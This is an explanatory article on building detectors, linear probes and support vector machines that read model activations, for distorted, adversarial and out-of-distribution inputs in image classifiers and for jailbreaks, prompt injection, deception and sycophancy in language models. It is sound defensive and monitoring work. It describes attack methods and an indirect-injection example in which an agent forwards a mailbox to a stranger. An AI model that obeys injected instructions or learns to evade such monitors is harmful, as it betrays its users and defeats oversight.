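# Detecting distorted and adversarial inputs with linear probes and support vector machines on model activations

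## Distorted inputs, adversarial inputs and the activations they produce

A neural network computes its answer through many intermediate numbers called activations. Each unit in the network computes one activation from the numbers it receives from earlier units, then passes it on. When an input is distorted, for example by ice on the camera lens, or someone has altered it to fool the network, the activations often form an unusual pattern, even if the final answer looks ordinary. A second, much smaller classifier, called the detector, can learn to recognise such patterns in the large network, called the base model, and raise an alarm. Much of the early work on these detectors concerned image classifiers. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now run them on language models that the public uses.

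### From pixels to probabilities

ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Its input is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer computes weighted sums over small patches of these numbers and passes each sum through a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. Deeper in the network, the grid of positions shrinks and the number of values at each position grows, until the last stage has a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 values at each position. Averaging over the grid leaves 2,048 activations, which form the last hidden layer.

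One more set of weighted sums turns those 2,048 numbers into 1,000 scores, one per class, which researchers call logits. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Apart from rounding, the probabilities always add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

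Layers change how easily a simple calculation can extract information about a photograph, but they can't add information that the pixels lacked. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured this by training a separate linear classifier to identify the object from the activations at each stage of ResNet-50. The error rate was 0.99 on the raw pixels and 0.31 at the last stage, and it fell at almost every step between. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image to save space, which would leave three numbers per image at the pixel stage. The pixel figure therefore probably exaggerates the contrast, but the steady fall through the later stages doesn't depend on it.

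Softmax probabilities are not a fully reliable sign of a problem input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They also found that the top probability tends to be lower for misclassified or unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones, so it still helps to detect them. The hidden layers hold far more numbers per image, so they are an obvious place to look for more evidence.

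### Four kinds of troublesome image

A distorted image is one that has been damaged without any intent to deceive. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard collection of these images, ImageNet-C, which covers 15 kinds of damage at five severities each. Most kinds have an everyday cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, frost when ice crystals coat the lens, and compression artefacts when software saves the picture as a JPEG.

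An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered to make a classifier misclassify it. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The classifier gave "panda" a probability of 57.7% before the change and "gibbon" 99.3% after it, though a person can see no difference between the two pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to distortions as a classifier's average performance over damage that occurs without an attacker, and robustness to attacks as its worst performance over every small change an attacker could choose.

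An out-of-distribution image is of a kind absent from the training data. For example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and aeroplanes, might receive a picture of a house number. It can only output one of those ten classes, so its answer will be wrong. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with naming the task of detecting such inputs.

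The last kind of image is an ordinary mistake, a clean image from a familiar class that the classifier still gets wrong. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) trained a single detector for all four kinds. Their CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 475 of the 10,000 test images.

The categories describe what makes an image a problem for the classifier, and they overlap. For example, a foggy photograph may also show an animal that was not in the training data. Distortion does not always cause an error, and many blurred images of dogs are still classified correctly.

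Three attacks recur in the literature. Two of them use the loss, which measures how far the classifier's output is from the right answer.

- The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step that moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.
- Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard strong test, maximises the loss within an allowed range of change by taking many small steps and pulling the image back into the range after each.
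- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong class.

All three calculate their changes from the base model's weights. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, call this the white-box setting, as opposed to black-box attacks, which are made without knowing the weights.

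### Why small changes leave large traces

Goodfellow and colleagues use a short calculation to show how a change too small to see can alter an activation by a lot. A unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and its weights have an average magnitude of m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change increases the sum, for a total increase of ε × m × n. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 150,528, the number of pixel values in a ResNet-50 image, the sum grows by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, so the effects cancel on average. If the weights all have about the same magnitude, the typical remaining change is ε × m × √n, or roughly 0.03.

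This arithmetic applies to a single unit connected to every pixel. Each unit in ResNet-50's early layers receives input from only a patch of the image, so the growth has to accumulate from layer to layer. Several experiments have looked for this growth. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017) tested the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot and found that random pixel changes barely moved the deep activations, while slight changes in an adversarial direction moved them a long way. Akhtar and Mian report that an attack that changes only one pixel fooled three networks on 70.97% of the images tested. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) traced the effect of such a change through a ResNet and found that it began small and local, then spread with depth until it strongly influenced more than a quarter of the last layer's map. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured the change at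 every layer for 12 combinations of dataset and model. Far more often than not, attacks amplified the change more than harmless alterations did, and most of the amplification frequently occurred in a single transition between layers rather than building up evenly.

These results are encouraging for building a detector, but each experiment compares an altered image with its clean original, which a detector in use doesn't have. It must decide whether a single set of activations looks normal, and a large shift could in principle move a panda image's activations into the region where gibbon images' activations normally lie. Only tests on single inputs can show whether the activations of altered inputs can be distinguished from normal ones.

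### From one vector to thousands

Software splits a language model's prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model replaces each token with a vector, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. Every layer updates every token's vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

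A language model produces one activation vector per token and per layer. For a prompt of 200 tokens, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces about 26 million activations, compared with 2,048 in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. A detector can't sensibly use them all. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) take the vectors from one layer near the middle of Google DeepMind's model and combine the evidence from all token positions into one score. Position matters because each vector can contain information only about its own token and the tokens before it.

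Prompts can be distorted or adversarial in roughly the same ways as images. Typing errors are the natural distortion, and the two main attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to make the model produce what its developers trained it to refuse, such as working malware requested inside a story about a hacker. A prompt injection may come from someone other than the user. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes the indirect form, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and a model working as the user's agent reads them and obeys them instead of the user. For example, a line in an incoming email might tell the agent to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger.

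Jailbreaks differ from adversarial images in two ways. An attacker on an image classifier usually makes only small changes so that the picture still looks innocent, whereas the author of a jailbreak can write anything. Errors are also harder to define for jailbreaks. Labelling a panda "gibbon" is clearly wrong, but whether a model should help with a given piece of security work depends on who wants it and why. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful requests about hacking closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems. A detector of harmful prompts will therefore make some mistakes because the category itself is unclear, and no amount of information in the activations would prevent them.

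### A small classifier on a frozen model

The method is the same for pictures and for text. The builder leaves the base model exactly as it is, runs it on many inputs already sorted into good and bad, and saves the activations from one or more layers. The builder then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest case the detector multiplies each activation hᵢ by a learned weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold τ:

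alarm if w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b > τ

A linear probe and a linear support vector machine both have this form and differ in how training chooses the weights. Either one has 2,049 parameters to learn on the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, while the network itself has about 25 million. Training is also fast because the base model needs to process each example only once. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could read saved activations from disk at 6,000 a second.

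Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study networks, not to detect bad inputs. They compared probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without affecting it. A probe can be trained to predict any labeled property, and its accuracy indicates how accessible that property is at a given layer. Near the end of the paper, they suggested trying probes in settings with adversarial examples.

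A researcher can learn something about a network from a probe that is right 80% of the time, but a detector has to classify each input individually, often from sources its builder never saw, and each mistake has consequences. Probes are attractive as detectors because the base model already computes the activations they use. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second language model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the service, while a probe adds only its own small calculation. They also argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough by itself. Their work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini. Across many of its products, Anthropic uses probes to detect prompt injection in the output of tools, such as web pages an agent has fetched.

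*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library of the same name that can run a probe while the model is writing and abort the request before the next token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces a linear probe's weighted sum with a small recurrent network that carries information from token to token. The service's output slowed by 0.6% when the probe ran on an extra graphics processor with 64 simultaneous users.

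### Scoring a detector

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of an alarm. If one input in a thousand is bad, a detector that never goes off is 99.9% accurate. Researchers therefore report errors on good and bad inputs separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good inputs that it flags. Suppose a detector has scored ten inputs, four of them bad, with higher scores meaning more suspicious:

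| Score | Input |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | bad |
| 0.80 | bad |
| 0.70 | good |
| 0.60 | bad |
| 0.40 | good |
| 0.35 | bad |
| 0.30 | good |
| 0.20 | good |
| 0.10 | good |
| 0.05 | good |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the top four inputs. These include three of the four bad inputs, so the TPR is 0.75, and one of the six good inputs, so the FPR is about 0.17. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but cuts the TPR to 0.5. Lowering it to 0.33 catches every bad input but raises the FPR to 0.33.

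The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR over all possible thresholds, and the AUROC is the area under it. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The ten inputs, four bad and six good, make 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The bad inputs at 0.95 and 0.80 each score higher than all six good ones, the one at 0.60 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than four. The bad input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a detector that ranked every bad input above every good one would reach 1.

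## Labelling examples and choosing which activations to read

A detector learns to reproduce its training labels, so the builder has to decide what the labels mean before collecting any data. Researchers have labelled inputs by whether the input was altered, whether the base model will err, or whether the request is malicious. These criteria often give the same input different labels. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog that the base model still classifies as "dog" is positive for alteration but negative for error.

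| Input | Altered? | Does the base model err? | Malicious? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp photograph of a dog, classified as "dog" | no | no | no |
| Blurred photograph of a dog, classified as "dog" | yes | no | no |
| Blurred photograph of a dog, classified as "cat" | yes | yes | no |
| Sharp photograph of a dog, classified as "cat" | no | yes | no |
| Plain request for malware, which the model refuses | no | no | yes |
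| Request for malware with an added string of characters that defeats the refusal | yes | yes | yes |

The best question depends on what happens after an alarm. Error labels make sense if the software throws away the classifier's answer, because rejecting the blurred dog would lose a correct answer. Gorbett and Blanchard used error labels, putting distorted and attacked images in the bad class only if the classifier got them wrong. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) likewise treats the purpose of detection as filtering out inputs that the classifier can't handle. Alteration labels suit an engineer who wants to know whether a lens has iced over or someone is attacking the system, since even a failed attack reveals an attacker. Neither kind of label would catch the plain request for malware in the table.

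Some labels also take more work to produce than others. A builder can get alteration labels automatically by altering clean images. Error labels require the true class of every image, and they apply to only one base model, because another model may misclassify different images. Labelling malice takes judgement, and Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts for many of their labels. A language model can do some of this work. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do real harm. They had GPT-4o rate the stakes from 1 to 10, along with its confidence, and discarded every example with a rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They filtered their test sets in the same way, so their scores cover only clear cases and are probably somewhat higher than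 they would be on unfiltered conversations.

Often a single score can't be used to answer two of these questions well. In *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, Carrara, Falchi and colleagues checked a classifier's answer by finding the training images with the most similar activations and measuring how strongly they supported the chosen class. At a threshold that made the two error rates equal, one of their best versions caught about 85% of attacked images but only 64% of ordinary mistakes. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best strategy must trade off catching misclassified inputs against catching unfamiliar ones, and recommends computing two scores.

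A detector can also measure something other than what was intended. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors meant to find unfamiliar images instead measure the classifier's uncertainty, or the distance between an image's activations and those of the training images. A classifier can be uncertain about a photograph of a familiar animal because two breeds look alike. They found that larger models and more data did not fix the mismatch. Training on labelled examples teaches the detector the intended distinction, but only for the kinds of input in the training set.

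### Matching, balancing and splitting the data

Good and bad examples should match in everything except the property being detected. If every blurred training photograph shows a dog and every sharp one shows a cat, a detector can get a perfect score by recognising dogs. When the labels mark whether an image was altered, the usual remedy is to pair each clean photograph with an altered copy of itself. When the labels mark whether the classifier made an error, both classes need to include distorted images. Gorbett and Blanchard used an SVM on activations from CIFAR-10 images to separate correctly classified distorted images from misclassified ones, with an AUROC of 0.956.

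An attack detector should also learn to ignore harmless changes. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) made a noisy copy and an attacked copy of each test image, and labelled the noisy copy harmless if the classifier still got it right. For malicious requests, the equivalent of the noisy copy is a harmless request on the same subject, such as a question about how a past data breach happened.

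Text examples can accidentally reveal their labels through format, length or individual words. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to distinguish test prompts from those of ordinary users. When the test prompts looked like benchmark questions and the others were casual, probes reached nearly 100% accuracy from the format alone. The study therefore included all four combinations of purpose and format, matched prompt lengths across classes, and removed leftover "Answer:" fields. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept using words like "minor" or "trivial" in the low-stakes examples it wrote. They trained a classifier only on which words were present, and used it to find and discard examples whose labels could be predicted from such words.

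Sometimes an input has to contain a clue to its label, but the builder can avoid reading activations from that part of the input. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built pairs in which a language model states the same fact after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Because the instruction contains the label, they read activations only from the words of the fact, which are identical in both versions. Any difference in those activations must come from the earlier instruction.

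The second rule is to balance the classes, at least for testing, so that a detector that never flags an input has an accuracy of only 50%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the class balance.

Discarding good examples to balance the training set can make a probe worse when bad examples are scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam detectors on a language model's activations with 1,750 legitimate emails and a varying number of spam emails. With 1 to 10 spam emails, the five best probes had an AUROC 0.045 higher on average than with balanced training. With 50 to 150, the advantage disappeared. On text-message spam, a source absent from training, the extra legitimate emails raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and slightly lowered the TPR at an FPR of 1%. For their linear probes, they weighted the training errors to keep the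 larger class from dominating. With 1,750 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails, an error on a spam email counts 175 times as much as an error on a legitimate one. They tested the probes on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages.

The third rule is to keep all versions of an image or prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. ImageNet-C contains 75 damaged versions of every photograph. If a builder splits these at random, almost every test image will have other versions of the same photograph in the training set, and the detector can score well by memorizing photographs. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) studied classifiers that sort malicious programs into families from pictures of their files. The classifiers were correct on 94.1% to 100% of the test pictures that had a near-copy in the training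 set. Accuracy fell when the near-copies were removed, and a control with training sets of equal size showed that leakage was the reason.

Splitting related examples between the training and test sets can greatly inflate a probe's accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects an earlier version in which a probe predicted which of two replies people preferred. Each pair of replies had produced two rows of data, one the exact negative of the other, and a random split often put one row in the training set and the other in the test set. The earlier version reported an accuracy of 84.5%. When the split kept each pair's rows together, accuracy was between 56% and 62%, depending on other settings.

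Leakage can also push a score below chance. A detector that has memorised a sharp photograph as "good" will tend to label its blurred copy "good" too, which is wrong when the labels mark alteration. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe whose data came in pairs with opposite labels. At one layer, its accuracy was 0.244 when pairs were split between the training and test sets and 0.56 when they were kept together. Careful splitting is therefore even more important with matched pairs, which protect against accidental clues.

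Some leaks between training and test data have no measurable effect on scores. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared ordinary splits with splits that kept all variants of a maths problem together, and the AUROCs agreed to within 0.003 for all five models. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, put near-copies of 37% of its test images back into the training set. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points against human labels but by 3.0 points against labels made by other models, because a model that memorises the copies also reproduces their labelling mistakes. A builder can't know in advance whether a leak will affect the scores, but preventing one takes little work. The builder only needs to number every source image or prompt, keep all examples with the same number on the same side of the split, and have the code confirm that no number appears on both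 sides.

### Layers of an image classifier

The last hidden layer is the natural place to start because the object's class is easiest to extract there, but it also feeds directly into the output that an attacker is trying to control. Carrara and colleagues used the similarity check described above to compare 12 stages of InceptionV3, another ImageNet classifier. They tested attacks using the fast gradient sign method, both in one step and in 20 smaller steps with the same limit on the total change to the image.

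| Stage read | One-step attack, accuracy | 20-step attack, accuracy | Ordinary mistakes caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First of the 12 | 58.3% | 60.9% | 45.7% |
| Eighth | 71.6% | 85.0% | 69.5% |
| Last | 74.5% | 52.8% | 79.0% |

Against the 20-step attack, detection from the last stage was barely better than chance (50%). Carrara and colleagues explain that early stages don't yet represent what the object is, while the attack has already pushed the final ones towards the wrong class. Ordinary mistakes were easiest to detect at the last stage, so the best layer depends on what is being detected as well as on the network. Many of those mistakes were on images with added noise, which made them easier to detect.

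Wójcik and colleagues found a different pattern in two other networks, where the one-step attack was visible after the first block of layers but stronger attacks, including Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent, became clear only near the end. The difference may come from what each method measures. Carrara and colleagues looked for a mismatch between an image's activations and its predicted class, which requires a layer that represents classes, whereas Wójcik and colleagues looked for activations that were unusual regardless of class. Whatever the cause, someone building a detector can't rely on another paper's results to choose the best layer.

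Reading several layers together guards against attacks that show up at different depths, but it adds more weights to learn from the same examples. Wójcik and colleagues avoided most of this increase by summarising the activations at the end of each block in two numbers. For each block, they trained a small network called an autoencoder to compress normal activations and then reconstruct them. The two numbers were the reconstruction error and the size of the compressed vector, and an SVM combined those from all the blocks. The detector cannot use any evidence that the summaries leave out.

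Softmax probabilities can give a detector evidence about the classifier's confidence, but listing them in class order makes that evidence harder to use. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives a dog photograph probabilities of 0.84 for dog, 0.11 for cat and 0.04 for frog, and gives a frog photograph 0.84 for frog, 0.11 for cat and 0.04 for dog. The two predictions are equally confident, but 0.84 appears in a different position in each, so the detector would have to learn to recognise confident predictions separately for dogs and frogs. Gorbett and Blanchard sort the values from largest to smallest, so that both photographs give 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and so on. The detector's first weight then always applies to the highest probability, and its second weight to the second highest.

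For CIFAR-10, the SVM's 2,058 inputs are the ten sorted softmax values and the 2,048 activations of the last hidden layer. Sorting removes the class from the softmax values, but the hidden activations still depend heavily on what the picture shows. Sorting also can't help when an attack produces a very confident wrong answer, as projected gradient descent usually did in the experiments.

### Layers and token positions in a language model

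In language models, too, the best layer varies with the task. Bajwa and Poesio compared all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that their probes detected deception best at layer 12, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) at layer 19 and high stakes at layer 20. They suggest that more complex properties become readable at later layers. Recognising sycophancy means combining the reply with the truth of the user's claim, whereas a deceptive instruction is a single contrast. Three behaviours are weak evidence for a general rule, and the best layer for high stakes also differs between models. It was at about 38% of the depth of the larger Llama model that McKenzie and colleagues used, compared with 62.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

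The builder must also choose which tokens' activations to read. The last prompt token is the only one whose activation can draw on the whole prompt, and reading it lets the detector flag an input before the model writes anything. However, the base model may not carry the relevant information forward to that token, and a detector that reads only one token may misclassify an input because of anything unusual there, such as a typo.

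Chat software adds formatting tokens around each message, and these can interfere with probes. They made up 53% of the tokens in Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes training examples and were identical in both classes. Averaging over them diluted the signal, so Bajwa and Poesio left them out. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a case in which the software inserted the start-of-text marker twice. With the duplicate, a probe on a Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.534, close to chance. Removing it changed both the selected layer and the score. A builder should therefore save training activations with exactly the formatting that the deployed model receives.

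### Combining evidence from many tokens

Pooling turns the vectors from many tokens into one score. Let hⱼ be the activation vector of token j in a prompt of n tokens, and let w·hⱼ be the weighted sum that a linear probe computes from it. The three main kinds of pooling are:

mean score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

maximum score = the largest of w·h₁, w·h₂, …, w·hₙ

attention score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + … + aₙ(v·hₙ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

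Mean and maximum pooling use one set of weights, w. Attention pooling learns two sets, v and q. It uses v to score each token, as the other methods use w, and q to calculate how much each token counts. These fractions, aⱼ, are the softmax of the values q·hⱼ.

Suppose the three tokens in the prompt "Write malware please" have scores of −1, 4 and 0. The mean is 1, the maximum is 4, and reading only the last token gives 0. For attention pooling, suppose that v gives the same scores and that q gives 0, 2 and 0. The exponentials of the q values are 1, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. The pooled score is about 3.0, because most of the weight falls on "malware".

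Adding 997 harmless tokens, for which both w and q give 0, lowers the mean to 0.003 and the attention score to about 0.03, but leaves the maximum at 4. Attention pooling is diluted less than the mean, but Kramár and colleagues still found dilution to be a problem with very long prompts. The maximum isn't diluted, but it is more likely to cause a false alarm as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance of being flagged.

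As a compromise, McKenzie and colleagues tried averaging the scores within a sliding window and taking the highest average. With a window of two tokens, the example scores 2 at both lengths. This limits how much one stray token can raise the score, and harmless text outside that window doesn't lower it.

Some researchers pool the vectors before computing the score. The order doesn't matter for the mean, but it does for the maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the highest value of each activation across all tokens. If two tokens have the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), the result is (3, 3), which matches neither token. With both weights equal to 1, the pooled vector scores 6, while each token alone scores 3.

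The best way to pool activations depends on the task. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention and mean pooling were among the best methods for detecting high-stakes conversations, while reading only the last token did consistently badly. They suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. Bajwa and Poesio found the same for high stakes on conversations from a new source, where the best mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.774 and the last-token probes about 0.69. For sycophancy, where the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final words, a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes did worst. By the same reasoning, the maximum or a sliding window should suit a short malicious instruction inside a long web page, and the mean or attention should suit intent that emerges gradually over a conversation.

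### Choosing a layer without using the test set

Trying every option on the test set and reporting the best score inflates the result, even if the data are perfectly split. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the limited size of the test set gives each measurement a random error of about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 measurements will be about 0.84 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

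The standard way to choose a layer is cross-validation on the training data. The builder sets the test set aside and divides the remaining source images or prompts into five parts, keeping all versions of each source in the same part. For every layer, the builder trains a probe on four parts and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. The builder then picks the layer with the best average score, trains the final detector on all the training data at that layer, and runs it once on the test set. The builder can choose the pooling method or the number of layers to combine in the same way.

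Bajwa and Poesio followed this procedure and took the earliest layer with the highest average AUROC. To save time, they compared layers using a simple probe that needs no iterative training. Its weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes. This may have put their other probes at a slight disadvantage, since a different layer could have suited them better. For deception, the choice of layer hardly mattered on familiar data, because every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), a study of where language models' layers are most informative, records both the best layer and the earliest layer that comes close to it. An early layer is useful because the detector can finish before the base model has computed the remaining layers.

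Leakage inside the training data can also make the choice of layer unreliable. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, the layer that scored 0.244 under the faulty split did no worse than chance when the split kept pairs together. If there are only a few bad examples, there may be none to spare for validation. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained with as few as one bad example, so they fixed the layer and other settings in advance, using earlier research as a guide for the spam task.

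## Training a linear probe or a support vector machine

Training a linear detector means using labeled activation vectors to choose the weights w and the constant b. The detector's score for an activation vector x is the weighted sum w·x plus b. During training, any score above 0 counts as an alarm, and the builder can change that threshold afterwards.

If one flat boundary separates the good training examples from the bad ones, many others usually do too, and they classify some new inputs differently. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, point out that not all of these boundaries will generalise well. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the boundary with the widest margin, which is the empty strip between the two classes.

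### The widest margin

Suppose a detector reads only two activations and has six training inputs. The good ones are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the bad ones are at (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3). The SVM's solution is w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −1.5, so the boundary is the line where the two activations add up to 3.

| Input | Label | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | good | −1.5 |
| (1, 0) | good | −1 |
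| (0, 1) | good | −1 |
| (2, 3) | bad | 1 |
| (3, 2) | bad | 1 |
| (3, 3) | bad | 1.5 |

Multiplying w and b by ten would multiply every score by ten without moving the boundary. To fix the scale, the SVM requires the nearest examples on each side to score exactly −1 and +1. The width of the margin follows from this. Moving a distance t straight across the boundary raises the score by t × ||w||, where ||w|| is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Crossing the margin raises the score from −1 to +1, a change of 2, so

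margin width = 2 / ||w||

In the example, ||w|| is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, so the margin is about 2.83 wide. No other boundary can have a wider margin. The point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) must lie on the good side of any margin, and the point halfway between (2, 3) and (3, 2) must lie on the bad side. Those two points are only about 2.83 apart.

A wider margin means a smaller ||w||. Training therefore minimises ½||w||² while requiring every good example to score −1 or less and every bad one +1 or more. (Squaring and halving make the calculation easier and don't change the answer.)

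The four inputs that score exactly −1 or +1 are called support vectors. Deleting (0, 0) or (3, 3) from the training set would leave the boundary where it is. Cortes and Vapnik show that w is always a weighted sum of the support vectors, with bad ones added and good ones subtracted. Here

w = 0.125 × [(2, 3) + (3, 2) − (1, 0) − (0, 1)] = (0.5, 0.5)

A small number of support vectors also gives reason to hope that the boundary will work on new inputs. When an SVM separates its training data without errors, its expected error rate on new inputs from the same source is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this bound, so the bound can be low even for a detector that uses thousands of activations. Cortes and Vapnik report a ratio as low as 0.03 on a real task. In the example the ratio is 4/6, which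 is too high for the bound to be useful.

### Hinge loss and the penalty C

Good and bad activations often overlap, and then no boundary meets all the requirements. The usual remedy is to allow violations and charge for them. Let y be +1 for a bad example and −1 for a good one. The charge is the hinge loss:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

The hinge loss is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, and it grows steadily as the example moves into the margin and across the boundary. For instance, a new input at (2, 2) scores 0.5, so the detector flags it, but it lies inside the margin. Its loss is 0.5 if it was bad and 1.5 if it was good.

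Training now minimises

½||w||² + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

where the builder chooses C. It might seem more natural to minimise the number of misclassified examples. Cortes and Vapnik explain that this problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves it quickly for large training sets, whereas the total size of the violations is easy to minimise.

To see what C does, add (2, 2) to the six training inputs with the label "good". The best boundary now depends on C:

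| C | w | b | Margin width | Score of (2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | 2.83 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | −4 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 4 or more | (2, 2) | −9 | 0.71 | −1 |

When C is 1, the boundary does not move and the new example, (2, 2), remains on the wrong side. When C is 4, all seven examples are on the correct side, but that single input has shrunk the margin to a quarter of its width. The narrower margin is worth accepting if many harmless inputs look like (2, 2), but not if that example was mislabelled. Builders can't tell which is true from the training set alone. They normally try several values of C, often powers of ten, and compare them with the same cross-validation they use to choose a layer.

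### Logistic regression

Researchers usually train linear probes by logistic regression. It produces the same kind of flat boundary, but it converts the score into a probability:

probability that the input is bad = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.5 gives 0.62, and a score of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) over the examples.

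The logistic loss never reaches zero. A bad example with a score of 1.5 has a hinge loss of 0 but a logistic loss of 0.20, so easy examples far from the boundary still have some influence on the weights. Logistic regression also has no solution when the training data are perfectly separable, because doubling a w and b that separate the data always makes the scores more extreme and lowers the loss. The standard fix is to add the same ½||w||² term that the SVM uses, again with a constant to set its strength.

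Logistic regression is the better choice when the builder wants a probability or wants to combine several pieces of evidence. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) used it to combine suspicion scores from several layers of an image classifier into a single probability that the image was adversarial. These probabilities depend on the mix of inputs in the training set. A probe trained on equal numbers of good and bad inputs gives probabilities that apply when half of all inputs are bad.

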